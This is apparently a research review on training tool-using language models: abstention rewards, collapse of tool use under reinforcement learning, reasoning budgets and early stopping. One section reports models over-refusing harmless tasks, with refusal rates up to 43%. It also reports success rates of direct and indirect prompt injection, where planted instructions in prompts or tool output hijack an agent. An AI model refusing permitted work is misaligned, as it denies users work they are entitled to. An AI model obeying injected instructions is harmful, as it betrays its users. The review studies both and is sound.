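Reinforcement learning can directly reward declining. For search agents, *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) proposes a base reward for abstaining of $1-p^*$, scaled by a "courage" factor, where $p^*$ is the model's estimated chance of answering correctly. Attempting an answer has an expected reward of $p^*$, so the base reward favors abstaining only if $p^*$ is below one half. A further penalty keeps the model from abstaining too often. To address the related problem of unnecessary calls, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, add attempts without tools to each GRPO group and penalize redundant calls mainly on easier questions. Compared with ordinary GRPO, this reduced tool calls by 18% to 25% in three settings and improved average performance by 7% to 10%.

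Software can catch some of the remaining errors. *ToolRLA* (2026) reports that calls to invented tools fell from about 8% to under 1% after GRPO, with a tool-name check and training examples of recovering from errors. A name check would stop a call to a nonexistent `get_restaurant_address`, but would let through a call to recalibrate a vehicle's sensors.

Missing tools are also a fairly easy case for larger models. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks, one to carry out and one to decline. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. The average across models was 67% when the reason to decline was an insufficient tool and 28% when it was conflicting evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 declined every insufficient-tool task whose feasible version they had completed.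 The study does not compare models with and without reasoning, but its results suggest that making models more capable does not inevitably cause the failures in SimpleToolHalluBench.

### Reasoning about safety before a call

A model may also need to decline an available tool call because it would do harm. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason explicitly about this decision. With their method, MOSAIC, the model writes a plan in a think block, optionally writes a safety check in a separate block, and then either calls a tool to continue the task or refuses. To refuse, it calls `refuse_unsafe_task`, a tool that ends the task and records a reason.

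The model makes four attempts at each task. A language model then compares every pair of attempts and picks the safer and more appropriate one. An attempt earns up to 3 points from these comparisons and up to 2 for correct format, minus a penalty for long turns. A justified refusal can therefore earn more than a completed task, unlike in SynTool.

Agarwal and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with the refusal tool but without the separate safety block, so that any reasoning about safety had to happen in the think block. They tested the models on harmful and harmless tasks, and on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in the prompt (direct) or in a tool's output (indirect):

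| Qwen2.5-7B | Untrained | Trained, think block only | Trained, with safety block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful tasks | 74% | 59% | 87% |
| Harm score (lower is better) | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Refuses harmless tasks | 13% | 7% | 15% |
| Direct injection succeeds | 55% | 49% | 42% |
| Indirect injection succeeds | 40% | 24% | 33% |

Training made the model less willing to refuse harmful tasks without the safety block and more willing with it. Six repeated runs with the block gave refusal rates between 75% and 94%, so the 59% rate without it probably reflects a real difference, although it comes from a single run. The difference in harm is much less certain, because harm in the repeated runs ranged from 0.03 to 0.15. The model without the block resisted indirect injection better, so more refusals did not always mean fewer successful attacks.

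Some models do not seem to need the separate block. After training, Qwen3-4B-Thinking used it on only 0.1% of turns and kept its safety reasoning in its ordinary think block, yet the success rate of direct injection fell from 46% to 29%. Training reduced Phi-4's refusals of harmless tasks from 43% to 19%, but it also reduced refusals of harmful tasks from 94% to 88%.

Agarwal and colleagues also gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the MOSAIC prompt and refusal tool without training them. Neither model refused any tasks at baseline. With the prompt and tool, both refused more than 90% of harmful tasks, but they also refused 19% and 24% of harmless ones. The baseline had no refusal tool, so the increase in refusals could come from reasoning about safety, from having a tool for refusing, or from both.

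## How reasoning in the training examples affects whether tool use lasts

A model can learn to call tools from examples and then stop calling them during reinforcement learning, even if the reward never penalizes a call. *PRIOR* (Hu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a November study from Berkeley and Meta, found that this depended heavily on the examples. A model trained on examples with many calls and little reasoning before each one almost stopped using tools. The short reasoning may be part of the cause, but selecting examples with longer reasoning improved accuracy much more clearly than it helped tool use last.

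### Three sets of examples, one training recipe

Hu and colleagues gave two tools to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images and text. Zoom crops and enlarges part of an image, and Code runs Python that the model writes. They built three sets of 2,000 examples, each with 750 that used Zoom, 750 that used Code, and the same 500 that used no tool. Each tool-using example contained one call in the first set, two or three in the second, and at least four in the third.

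The sets had similar total lengths, so examples with more calls had less reasoning before each one. That reasoning averaged 623 tokens per call in the one-call examples, 302 in the examples with two or three calls, and 161 in those with four or more. For Code alone, it fell from 991 tokens to 134.

After SFT on one of these sets, each model received the same 32 updates of GRPO, with 512 questions per update and five attempts per question. The reward depended only on the final answer, and an attempt could make at most eight calls. Tool-N1 had gained nothing from SFT before reinforcement learning, but here SFT gave the three models very different starting points. The researchers tested them on 6,431 questions from five benchmarks, mostly about charts and mathematics, with the tools available and again with the tools removed:

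| Calls per example | Used a tool, after SFT | Used a tool, after RL | Accuracy after SFT, tools on / off | Accuracy after RL, tools on / off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 67.7% | 75.0% | 59.34 / 59.65 | 67.67 / 67.66 |
| Two or three | 58.5% | 20.8% | 47.43 / 62.14 | 67.66 / 70.56 |
| Four or more | 50.6% | 5.4% | 43.45 / 63.52 | 66.24 / 68.90 |

With tools available, the final accuracies are within 1.5 points of one another, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have missed the difference in behavior. The one-call model still used a tool on three quarters of the questions, but it did just as well without any. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) found that two other trained agents also often called tools on problems they could already solve without them.

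After SFT on examples with many tool calls, the model scored 20 points lower with tools than without them. Reinforcement learning reduced the gap to under 3 points, partly by making the model stop calling tools.

### Deriving the rate of change

Hu and colleagues explain the pattern with a short derivation. Take a single question, and let $p(\tau)$ be the probability of a complete attempt $\tau$, including its reasoning, calls, tool outputs and answer. The reward $R(\tau)$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $A$ is the average reward, or accuracy. Assume that a small training step of size $h$ multiplies the probability of every correct attempt by $e^{h}$, then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. As the steps become very small, this gives

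$$\frac{dp(\tau)}{dt} = \big(R(\tau) - A\big)\,p(\tau).$$

Correct attempts gain probability and wrong ones lose it. Now let $I$ be the share of attempts that use a tool, $C$ their accuracy, and $D$ the accuracy of attempts without tools. Summing the equation over all tool-using attempts gives

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = IC - AI = I(C - A).$$

Overall accuracy is a weighted average, $A = IC + (1-I)D$, so $C - A = (1-I)(C-D)$, and therefore

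$$\frac{dI}{dt} = I(1-I)(C-D).$$

Tool use grows only if attempts with tools are right more often than attempts without them. The factor $I(1-I)$ is largest when half the attempts use tools and close to zero when nearly all or nearly none do. Reasoning does not appear in the formula, so it can affect tool use only by changing one of these three quantities, for instance by making attempts with tools more accurate.

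Suppose half the attempts use a tool, and 40% of those attempts are right, compared with 60% of the direct answers. The share of attempts that use a tool then changes at a rate of $0.5 \times 0.5 \times (0.4 - 0.6) = -0.05$, so a step of size 0.1 lowers it from 50% to about 49.5%. The same method gives $dC/dt = C(1-C)$ for the accuracy $C$ of tool-using attempts, which rises from 40% to about 42.4% in the same step.

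*Pixel Reasoner* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had already described this trap. A model new to image tools often fails with them, and many training questions don't need them, so reinforcement learning teaches the model to avoid the tools before it has learned to use them well.

### How well the formula fits

The results in the table allow a rough check of the formula. If the model's direct answers are as accurate as its answers with the tools removed, then $C - D$ equals the difference between the tools-on and tools-off scores, divided by $I$. Before reinforcement learning, this is about −0.5 points for the one-call model, −25 for the middle one and −40 for the many-call model. As the formula predicts, tool use then fell most in the many-call model, which had the largest deficit, and did not fall in the one-call model, which had almost none.

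But the formula cannot explain how far tool use fell. Under these idealized dynamics, a correct attempt never loses probability, so tool use cannot drop below the initial share of attempts that used a tool and were correct. In the numerical example, it would level off at 40%, the share of initially correct attempts that used a tool. For the many-call model, the same rough estimate puts the minimum at about 12%, but tool use ended at 5.4%, and at 0.12% when Hu and colleagues extended training to 64 updates.

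The derivation simplifies real training. It assumes a fixed question and a finite set of possible attempts, each with some initial probability, and it changes those probabilities directly. GRPO instead samples a few attempts, divides by the standard deviation of their rewards, clips the update and changes weights that every question shares. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their equation does not describe GRPO exactly.

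Shared weights could turn a moderate decline into a collapse. As Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, set out, an update on attempt $j$ changes the log-probability of attempt $i$ by about

$$\eta A_j\, U_i^\top U_j,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $A_j$ is the advantage of attempt $j$, and each $U$ is the gradient of an attempt's log-probability. If the product $U_i^\top U_j$ is negative, rewarding a correct direct answer makes a correct tool-using attempt less likely. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, found a similar effect even in a model of GRPO on a single question. The correct approach that starts with the highest probability eventually displaces the other correct ones. Neither paper tested tool calls.

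$C$ and $D$ also refer to the same question, while benchmark averages mix questions. A model might call tools mainly on hard questions, which would make tool use look worse than it is. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (Kang, Diao and colleagues, 2026) compared attempts at the same question. When the model tried tools on a question, its tool-using attempts all failed about 40% of the time, while its direct attempts all failed about 25% of the time. This suggests that tools lowered accuracy, but the model used them in only 20% to 35% of its attempts, and a smaller group of attempts is more likely to fail completely by chance. If every attempt had a 50% chance of success, two attempts would both fail 25% of the time, but six would all fail only 1.6% of the time.

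### Keeping the examples with the longest reasoning

To test whether reasoning mattered, Hu and colleagues ranked the many-call examples by the average number of reasoning tokens before each call, ranking Zoom and Code examples separately, and kept the highest-ranked ones. They made one subset of 720 examples, with about 50% of the original training tokens, and another of 320 examples, with about 25%. They trained on the larger subset for two passes and the smaller one for four, which kept the total number of training tokens about the same, and then repeated the same reinforcement learning.

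They also drew two random subsets of the 25% size. The plain one matched the filtered subset's number of Zoom, Code and direct-answer examples and its token count. The matched one also approximated its mix of source datasets, calls per example and total lengths. Accuracy after reinforcement learning, with tools available, was:

| Training examples | V*Bench | ChartQA | MathVista | WeMath | CharXiv | Overall |
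|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All many-call examples | 84.29 | 85.48 | 65.10 | 57.30 | 31.40 | 66.24 |
| Longest reasoning, 50% | 84.82 | 85.36 | 67.70 | 58.79 | 37.20 | 67.92 |
| Longest reasoning, 25% | 86.91 | 87.72 | 68.90 | 60.57 | 38.40 | 69.75 |
| Plain random, 25% | 81.68 | 82.20 | 66.90 | 60.34 | 35.80 | 66.67 |
| Matched random, 25% | 85.34 | 87.16 | 67.40 | 57.14 | 38.80 | 68.39 |

The 25% subset with the longest reasoning scores 3.51 points higher than the full set. Random selection accounts for 0.43 points of that gain, matching the random selection to the filtered subset's mix of examples adds 1.72, and choosing examples with longer reasoning adds the remaining 1.36. The mix matters because filtering cut one source of Zoom examples from 15.2% to 2.2% of the data. The 50% subset has no random control of the same size, and it scored lower than the matched random subset, which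 used half as many tokens per pass.

The main gain is smaller across repeated runs. Over three random seeds, the full set averaged 67.47 (standard deviation 1.08) and the 25% subset averaged 69.58 (0.19), a difference of 2.11 points. The full-set run in the table was the worst of its three. With so few runs, a *t*-test that allows for unequal variances gives $p \approx 0.07$. The random subsets have only one run each, so the 1.36-point lead over the matched random subset is weak evidence on its own. Filtering the full set also raised accuracy on a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, from 72.67 to 74.35.

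Another experiment changed the reasoning while keeping the questions and calls the same. Hu and colleagues took the 720 examples in the 50% subset and deleted sentences from the middle of each reasoning segment until about half its tokens remained. Accuracy fell on all five benchmarks, from 67.92 to 65.85 overall. This is the most direct evidence that the reasoning itself helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of length. Training made four passes over the shortened examples and two over the originals, so the same calls and answers were repeated twice as often. The deletions also left gaps in the reasoning. A shortened example might still include the decision to zoom in on an axis but omit why the axis matters.

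The subset of examples chosen by total reasoning scored 65.15, below the full set, probably because an example with many calls can have a large total even if it explains each call only briefly.

### Number of calls or reasoning per call?

In the original three sets, the examples with more calls also had less reasoning per call, so either difference could have caused the collapse. Filtering largely separates the two, because it raised the average reasoning per call from 161 to 263 tokens but lowered the average number of calls in tool-using examples only from 5.02 to 4.82. Fewer calls alone therefore can't explain the gain in accuracy.

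It did much less to preserve tool use. In the longer training run, Hu and colleagues recorded the share of questions on which each model used a tool:

| Training examples | Start | 8 updates | 16 | 24 | 32 | 48 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All many-call examples | 59.80% | 12.34% | 6.29% | 4.92% | 2.11% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| Longest reasoning, 25% | 58.48% | 36.02% | 2.89% | 7.11% | 5.20% | 8.79% | 19.10% |

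When the main experiment ended after 32 updates, both models had almost stopped using tools. The filtered examples had nearly as much reasoning per call as the examples with two or three calls (263 tokens compared with 302), yet tool use fell to about 5% instead of 21%. The number of calls therefore probably matters separately from the amount of reasoning per call.

The later recovery to 19.10% comes from a single run, but *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* (2026) also reports a temporary collapse, at step 200, in a model that later settled at a 75% call rate.

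Many calls could hurt by giving an attempt more chances to fail. If each call has a 10% chance of derailing an attempt, only 59% of attempts with five calls get through. After SFT, the many-call model averaged 5.59 calls when it used tools, so some attempts may also have hit the eight-call limit or run out of tokens. Call patterns also mattered in *ParaVT* (2026), which concerns agents that watch video. Adding 12% of examples with parallel calls improved the model after SFT, but it then made no tool calls during reinforcement learning.

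A proper test would compare one-call and many-call examples, each with short and with long reasoning. If tool use also collapsed after training on one-call examples with only 161 tokens of reasoning, short reasoning would be enough to cause the collapse.

### What the longer reasoning improved

Hu and colleagues used GPT-6.1-Sol to judge samples of tool use on MathVista and WeMath. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on the filtered examples chose a suitable tool with suitable arguments more often, in 35.5% of calls on MathVista compared with 21.5%, and in 65.6% on WeMath compared with 57.1%. It also made better use of Code's output, correctly interpreting and applying successful results 71.3% of the time on MathVista, compared with 41.9%.

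The model did not consistently get better at deciding whether to make a first call. The judge rated this decision as justified more often on WeMath (43.8% compared with 18.2%) but less often on MathVista (46.9% compared with 62.5%). Most of these percentages are consistent with samples of 32 attempts, so they are imprecise. The researchers hypothesized that reasoning helps a model learn when tools are useful, but the clearer gains were in how it used them.

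They also report that having tools available lowered the full-set model's score by 2.66 points and raised the filtered model's by 1.18. Tool calls cannot explain all of these changes. With tools available, the filtered model answered 25 more of ChartQA's 2,500 questions correctly (1.00 point), but it used a tool on only 15 questions (0.6%). At least 10 of the extra correct answers must have come from something else, such as the different prompt or random variation in the answers.

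### Why many calls worked in ASTER

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *ASTER*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 to solve competition mathematics with Python, using examples written by another model. They kept only examples with correct answers and no failed code, and compared SFT on three groups: examples with at most one tool call (22,000 examples), at most five (37,000) and at least nine (4,000). After the same reinforcement learning, which also rewarded only correct answers, the model trained on examples with at least nine calls scored highest on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and the model trained on examples with at most one scored lowest. The models' tool use also stayed close to the pattern in their examples.

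The formula may reconcile the two results. Every example in ASTER's many-call group used tools, while a quarter of those in each of Hu and colleagues' sets did not. If SFT leaves a model using Python in 99% of its attempts, $I(1-I)$ is about 0.01, compared with 0.25 for a model that uses it half the time. The same disadvantage in accuracy would then reduce tool use 25 times more slowly, giving the model time to learn to use the tool well. The model seems to have needed that time, since its final version scored 54.6% on AIME 2025 after SFT, far below the original model's 72.7% without tools, and reinforcement learning then raised the score to 85.0%.

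The tasks and limits also differed. Exact calculation helps with competition mathematics, whereas a model can often read a chart without zooming in. ASTER allowed 50 calls per attempt. In a separate test, a model trained with that limit scored 83.0% when allowed 256 calls and 32.3% when allowed two. A model trained with a limit of 10 scored 77.7% with 256 calls and 51.5% with two. Examples with many calls may therefore prepare a model poorly for training with a limit of eight.

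Zhang, He and colleagues do not report how much reasoning came before each call, so their result does not contradict the claim that this reasoning matters. They also criticize some earlier training examples for short, reactive reasoning. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, found that their strongest agents reasoned longer and made fewer calls, over 70% of which succeeded. This is only a correlation, and stronger agents may simply be better at both reasoning and tool use. A habit of long reasoning did not sustain tool use by itself. When Yu, Yang and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 without first training it on tool-use examples, its calls fell to zero.

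### Rewarding the calls themselves

Developers can also sustain tool use by rewarding it. *PyVision-RL* (2026) adds 0.1 to the reward for each call, but only if the final answer is correct. Under the same idealized dynamics, tool use then grows whenever attempts that use tools receive more reward on average than those that don't. In the earlier numerical example, attempts with six calls would receive $0.4 \times 1.6 = 0.64$ on average, compared with 0.6 for direct answers, so tool use would grow even though it made the answers less accurate.

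Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, tested a bonus of this kind on a 7-billion-parameter model with a zoom tool, using questions about where objects are in three dimensions. The model initially used the tool in about 20% of attempts. After ordinary reinforcement learning, it used the tool in about 2%, and its accuracy was 59.2%. The researchers had excluded attempts that exceeded the turn limit, so penalties for exceeding it cannot explain the decline. With the bonus, the model used the tool in every attempt, but its accuracy was only slightly higher, at 59.9%.

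Encouraging more varied attempts worked better, raising accuracy to 62.9%, although tool use still fell to about 3%. The same method reached only 57.8% when the researchers banned the tool throughout training, so the model seems to have benefited from using the tool earlier in training.

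## Fixed reasoning budgets and prefilled function names

Developers can also control the length of a model's reasoning at run time. The simplest way is to state a limit in the prompt. *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that this shortens reasoning with a slight loss of accuracy. However, the model can still exceed the limit. A hard budget cuts off the reasoning at the limit, even in the middle of a sentence.

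In *Brief Is Better*, Qi (2026) set hard token budgets for reasoning before tool calls. Three small models did far better with 32 tokens of reasoning than with none, and two of them did worse with 256 tokens than with none. However, one of these models scored far higher in another study than it did without reasoning in this one, so much of the apparent benefit probably comes from the prompts.

### Stopping the model after a set number of tokens

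Qi used 200 tasks from BFCL's Multiple category, each with two to four available functions and needing one call. In the version without reasoning, the prompt includes an instruction to respond immediately and ends with "JSON:". In the other versions, the instruction is to think step by step in at most $d$ tokens, and the prompt ends with "Reasoning:". After $d$ tokens, the software stops the model and appends a request for the function call "based on the above reasoning", again ending with "JSON:". The model then has up to 256 tokens for the call. It always picks the most probable next token.

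| Reasoning budget | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Phi-3-mini (3.8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | 40.5% | 29.5% |
| 32 tokens | 64.0% | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| 64 | 58.0% | 78.5% | 83.5% |
| 128 | 51.5% | 36.0% | 74.5% |
| 256 | 25.0% | 18.0% | 66.5% |
| 512 | 22.5% | 14.0% | 57.5% |

Fewer than 32 reasoning tokens may be enough. With 16 tokens, about one short sentence, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 71.5% and the larger one 84.5%. On a subset of 100 tasks, the smaller model scored 68% with eight tokens.

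Reasoning did not help on every task. With 32 tokens of reasoning, the smaller Qwen model solved 60 tasks that it had failed without reasoning, but failed 20 that it had solved. Reasoning only on the tasks where it helped would have raised the model's score from 64% to 74%. Qi tried to predict when reasoning would help from the model's initial uncertainty about the function name, but no cutoff did better than always using 32 tokens.

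### Which errors the reasoning fixed

Qi sorted the smaller Qwen model's errors by type:

| Budget | Correct | Invented function | Wrong available function | Right function, wrong arguments | No readable JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | 3.0% | 30.5% | 19.5% | 3.0% |
| 32 tokens | 64.0% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 32.0% | 0.0% |
| 128 | 51.5% | 8.5% | 10.5% | 29.0% | 0.5% |
| 256 | 25.0% | 18.0% | 28.0% | 27.5% | 1.5% |
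| 512 | 22.5% | 20.0% | 32.5% | 23.5% | 1.5% |

With 32 tokens of reasoning, the model chose the right function in 96% of tasks, up from 63.5%. When it chose the right function, it got the arguments right 67% of the time, compared with 69% without reasoning, so the whole gain came from choosing the right function more often. One of Qi's examples shows how reasoning could help with that choice. Asked for the area of a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5, the model writes that it can use Heron's formula, then calls `math.triangle_area_heron`. Having "Heron" in the reasoning makes that function name a likely continuation.

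With 256 tokens of reasoning, the model chose the right function in only 52.5% of tasks, and its arguments were right in 48% of those. Qi concludes that long reasoning actively misdirects the model. In one example, a task called `multiple_4`, the available functions calculate an object's displacement and its final speed. The model correctly chooses displacement after 32 tokens, but after 256 it calls `find_max_value`, which does not exist. Similarly, on a weather task, it invents a function called `photosynthesis.process`.

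The model more likely finished with the weather and moved on to a different problem, since even bad reasoning about the weather seems unlikely to lead to photosynthesis. Neither Qwen model ever ended its reasoning before the budget ran out, on any task at any budget. Qi argues that the models therefore had no natural stopping point, so the long budgets can't have pushed them past it. But chat models normally end their replies, so their failure to stop here suggests that the prompts were plain text, without the markers that separate turns in a chat. Given such a prompt, a model may answer the question, then make up another and start answering that. Some of the larger model's outputs do continue into a new turn beginning "Human: Given the following". If the smaller model had invented a biology question by its 256th token, the request for a call "based on the above reasoning" would naturally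 produce a biology function.

The Phi-3 result fits this explanation. With a budget of 256 tokens, Phi-3 ended its reasoning early in 68% of tasks and still scored 37 points higher than it did without reasoning. Its accuracy fell by a further 9 points, or 18 tasks, when the budget rose to 512. Phi-3 had still been reasoning at 256 tokens in the other 64 tasks, so those could account for the entire drop. Qi also attributes Phi-3's resilience to its ability to stop reasoning, but treats the Qwen models' decline as a failure of reasoning.

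Qi ruled out one simpler explanation, that the model forgets the required format during long reasoning. On 100 tasks, a reminder of the format just before the call raised the smaller Qwen model's accuracy from 63% to 75% with 32 tokens of reasoning, but lowered it from 22% to 15% with 256. A reminder would not help a model that was already working on the wrong problem.

### Making the model name a function first

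Since short reasoning mainly helped with choosing a function, Qi tried a prefill that makes the model choose one immediately. The prompt ends with "Function:", and the model continues with a function name and the main arguments, in at most 30 tokens. The software then prompts the model for the JSON call as before.

This scored 64.0% on the smaller Qwen model and 83.0% on the larger one, which was about as accurate as 32 tokens of free reasoning and less accurate than 16. Its advantage is that none of the final calls named an invented function, whereas five out of 200 (2.5%) did after 32 tokens of free reasoning. Qi calls this a structural guarantee, but the prefill only makes the model write something after "Function:". The smaller model wrote a name that was not on the list in one task and the larger model did so in three, although their final calls did not repeat the mistake. Zero errors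 in 200 tasks is also compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.8%.

To guarantee an available function, the software has to restrict the output. Qi built such a version for comparison. The model first reasons freely. The software then writes the beginning of the JSON itself, up to the function's name, and gives each available name $f$ a score,

$$s(f) = \sum_{j} \log P(f_j \mid x, r, f_{<j}),$$

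where $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the reasoning and $f_j$ is the $j$-th token of the name. The context also includes the JSON written so far. The software inserts the name with the highest score, and the model continues with the arguments.

| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, free choice of name | 44.0% | 40.5% |
| No reasoning, forced name | 47.5% | 58.5% |
| 32 tokens, free choice of name | 64.0% | 82.5% |
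| 32 tokens, forced name | 62.5% | 63.5% |
| 256 tokens, free choice of name | 25.0% | 18.0% |
| 256 tokens, forced name | 58.0% | 33.5% |
| "Function:" prefill | 64.0% | 83.0% |

On the larger model, the prefill beats the forced name by 19.5 points. Qi takes this as evidence that the prefill works because of structured reasoning, and not just because it restricts the output. But after 32 tokens of reasoning, the forced method chose the right function in all 200 tasks, and all its failures were in the arguments. The same model scored 82.5% with the same amount of reasoning and no restriction, so inserting the name seems to have made the arguments worse.

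Qi's explanation is that the model reads the inserted name as fixed text instead of generating it, which shifts the distribution of what it writes next. This can't be the whole explanation, because a model's next-token probabilities depend on the tokens in its context, regardless of who put them there. The prefill method also has the software insert text before the call. A more plausible cause is how the software divides the text into tokens. A model might normally write a quotation mark and the characters after it as a single token. If the software cuts the text at the quotation mark, the model has to continue from a sequence it rarely saw in training. In Qi's examples of failures, the model follows the inserted name with malformed text or a new "Human:" turn instead of arguments. The forced version may therefore have had a fault, which makes the comparison between 83.0% and 63.5% weak evidence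 about reasoning.

The forced version also casts doubt on the claim that long reasoning misdirects the model. After 256 tokens of reasoning, the smaller model gave the right function the highest score in every task, but when it was free to write any name, it chose a wrong or invented function in 46% of tasks. If both figures are correct, the model still favored the right function among those available, and its problem was in producing the call.

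### Why the score without reasoning is so low

Zhang and colleagues tested the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on BFCL's Multiple category before training Tool-N1 from it, and they report 94.5% using the benchmark's official script. Qi reports 40.5% without reasoning. This 54-point gap is larger than the 42 points the model gained from 32 tokens of reasoning.

A difference in the tasks is unlikely to explain it. Task names like `multiple_4` indicate the non-live category, and all of Zhang and colleagues' scores there are multiples of 0.5%, as expected with 200 tasks. Qi also used 200, so the two sets are probably identical. Even on BFCL's live version of the category, which users wrote, the model scored 74.93%.

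Scoring could explain some of the gap. Qi wrote a separate scorer, which searches the output for a JSON call and compares each argument with a list of acceptable values. It may be stricter than the official checker in some respects. But the same model scored 84.5% with this scorer after 16 tokens of reasoning, so a uniformly stricter scorer could account for only about 10 of the 54 points.

The prompt, including how well its output suits the scorer, is therefore the most likely cause of most of the gap. Without reasoning, the 7-billion-parameter model chose a wrong available function in 16.0% of tasks and an invented one in fewer than 1%. In more than 42% of tasks, it must have chosen the right function with the wrong arguments or failed to produce readable JSON. When the software wrote the beginning of the JSON and forced the function name, accuracy without reasoning rose by 18 points. Better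 choices of function can explain at most 7.5 of those points, so the rest probably came from help with the format. On the subset of 100 tasks, the smaller model also gained 7 points without reasoning when Qi added a reminder of the format.

Zhang and colleagues' baseline is not entirely stable either, since the untrained model's average differs between their tables. Still, results from other models suggest that a score near 90% without reasoning is normal on these tasks. Song, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkBrake*, ran newer Qwen3 models on the same category, with their usual reasoning and with the think block closed as soon as it opened:

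| Model | With reasoning | With an empty think block |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 89.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.0% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.0% | 87.5% |

Reasoning adds 2.5 to 5.5 points here, far less than the 42 points in Qi's study.

Most of Qi's gain on the larger Qwen model therefore seems to reflect a low baseline. A few words of reasoning, or the different line that introduces the JSON, may have helped the model produce a well-formed answer. Fewer wrong or invented function names can account for at most 17 of the 42 points gained. With the official script, the model scored 10 points higher than it did at its best budget in Qi's study. The evidence that short reasoning helps choose a function is better for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which gave wrong or invented names more often, but its baseline needs the same check. Qi could repeat the experiment with each model's own chat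 format and the official checker, and stop the reasoning whenever the model starts a new turn.

Long reasoning also seems much less harmful in models trained to reason. On the Multiple category, Qwen3-4B wrote an average of 744 reasoning tokens, more than Qi's largest budget, and still scored 92.0%. Much of that reasoning may be unnecessary. *Entropy After &lt;/Think&gt; for reasoning model early exiting* (2025) asked an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model for the call at different points in its reasoning on single-turn BFCL requests. For most requests, the model could produce the correct call very early. Further reasoning brought no obvious improvement, sometimes correcting a formatting error and sometimes making one worse. For simple requests like these, a short budget would mainly save time and money.

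### Stopping when the model is nearly ready

A fixed budget allows the same amount of reasoning for a triangle problem as for a request that needs five calls. ThinkBrake stops the reasoning when the model is close to ending it on its own. In an earlier version of *ThinkBrake*, Oh, Song and colleagues observed that small reasoning models often reach a valid call and then corrupt its arguments by continuing to think.

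Song and colleagues give an example from BFCL in which a user asks for the area and perimeter of a circle with radius 5 and the circumference of another with diameter 10. The tools calculate a circle's area, a circle's circumference and a rectangle's perimeter. Qwen3-4B works out that a circle's perimeter is its circumference and that a radius of 5 means a diameter of 10. It then repeatedly changes its answer on whether the user is asking for the same calculation twice. Closing the think block at some points in this reasoning would have produced the right calls, but closing it later would have produced the wrong ones.

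At the end of each sentence, ThinkBrake compares the probability of the closing think tag, $p_{\text{end}}$, with that of the most likely other token, $p_{\text{top}}$. It closes the reasoning if

$$\log \frac{p_{\text{top}}}{p_{\text{end}}} \le \tau.$$

For most of the models, the threshold $\tau$ is 0.1, so the closing tag must be at least 90% as likely as the best alternative. If the most likely start to the next sentence is "Wait", with a probability of 0.40, and the closing tag has a probability of 0.37, the log ratio is 0.08 and the reasoning ends. If the probabilities are instead 0.06 and 0.03, the log ratio is 0.69 and the model continues reasoning.

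The difference between the two probabilities is 0.03 in both cases, so a rule based on the difference would treat them alike. Song and colleagues tested such a rule, and it often stopped models when their next-token predictions were uncertain. It cut the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Thinking from 90.5% to 42.5% on non-live BFCL requests that need several calls to different functions. With the log ratio, accuracy stayed at 90.5% and the model used 28% fewer reasoning tokens.

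The rule requires no training, but it does require choosing a threshold. Song and colleagues chose thresholds for three models using mathematics problems, and applied the Qwen value to the whole Qwen3 family. Phi-4-Reasoning needed a threshold of 2.5, at which the closing tag can be about 12 times less likely than the best alternative.

They tested six models on eight BFCL categories and two from Meta-Tool, a benchmark for choosing tools. Two of the live BFCL categories appear to have only 16 and 24 tasks, judging by the possible scores. The paper highlights an improvement of about 8 points for Qwen3-4B-Thinking on one of these, which is only two tasks. The averages below leave out both small categories and weight the other eight equally:

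| Model | Accuracy, full reasoning | Accuracy, ThinkBrake | Reduction in reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 85.1% | 85.9% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 84.7% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.3% | 83.5% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.7% | 84.0% | 5.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 56.2% | 49.6% | 12.6% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 80.9% | 80.0% | 3.1% |

For the Qwen3 models, ThinkBrake saves tokens with little or no loss of accuracy, but there is no clear sign that it prevents errors overall. It lowered DeepSeek-R1-7B's accuracy on simple non-live requests from 57.8% to 45.3%. The rule is also less safe on harder problems, even for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, whose accuracy fell by 10 and 13 points on two sets of competition mathematics problems.

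A model can also learn to stop reasoning earlier by itself. Song and colleagues used DPO to train Qwen3-4B-Thinking on about 1,300 pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, with ThinkBrake's solution preferred in each pair. The trained model used 10% to 24% fewer reasoning tokens on the tool benchmarks, and its accuracy changed by about one point at most. Training took 20 minutes on two GPUs and removes the need to monitor token probabilities at run time.

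### How much better stopping could be

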